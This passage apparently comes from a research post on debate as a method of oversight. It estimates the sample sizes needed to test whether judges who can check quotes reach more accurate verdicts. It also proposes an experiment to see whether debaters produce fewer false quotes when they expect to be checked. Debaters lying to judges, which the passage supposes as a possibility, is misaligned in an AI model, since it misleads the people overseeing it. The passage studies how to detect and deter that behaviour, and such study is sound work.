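| Quotes and arguments | 65% | 85% |

With the arguments held fixed, checking would add 20 points. The arguments would add 5 points for judges who couldn't check and 10 for those who could, perhaps because people can learn from a good argument which page to open. Reliably detecting a difference between 75% and 85% would take roughly 250 verdicts in each group, or about 1,000 altogether. This is feasible, since Khan and colleagues collected 953 in their main test with human judges.

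Debaters may lie less if they expect the judge to check, and an experiment with fixed transcripts would still miss this benefit. To measure it, the researchers could ask for new debates, tell only half the debaters that the judge will be able to look up their quotes, and then show both sets to judges who can all check. If the warned debaters produced fewer false quotes and their judges were more often right, the expectation of checking would have helped, apart from the checking itself.
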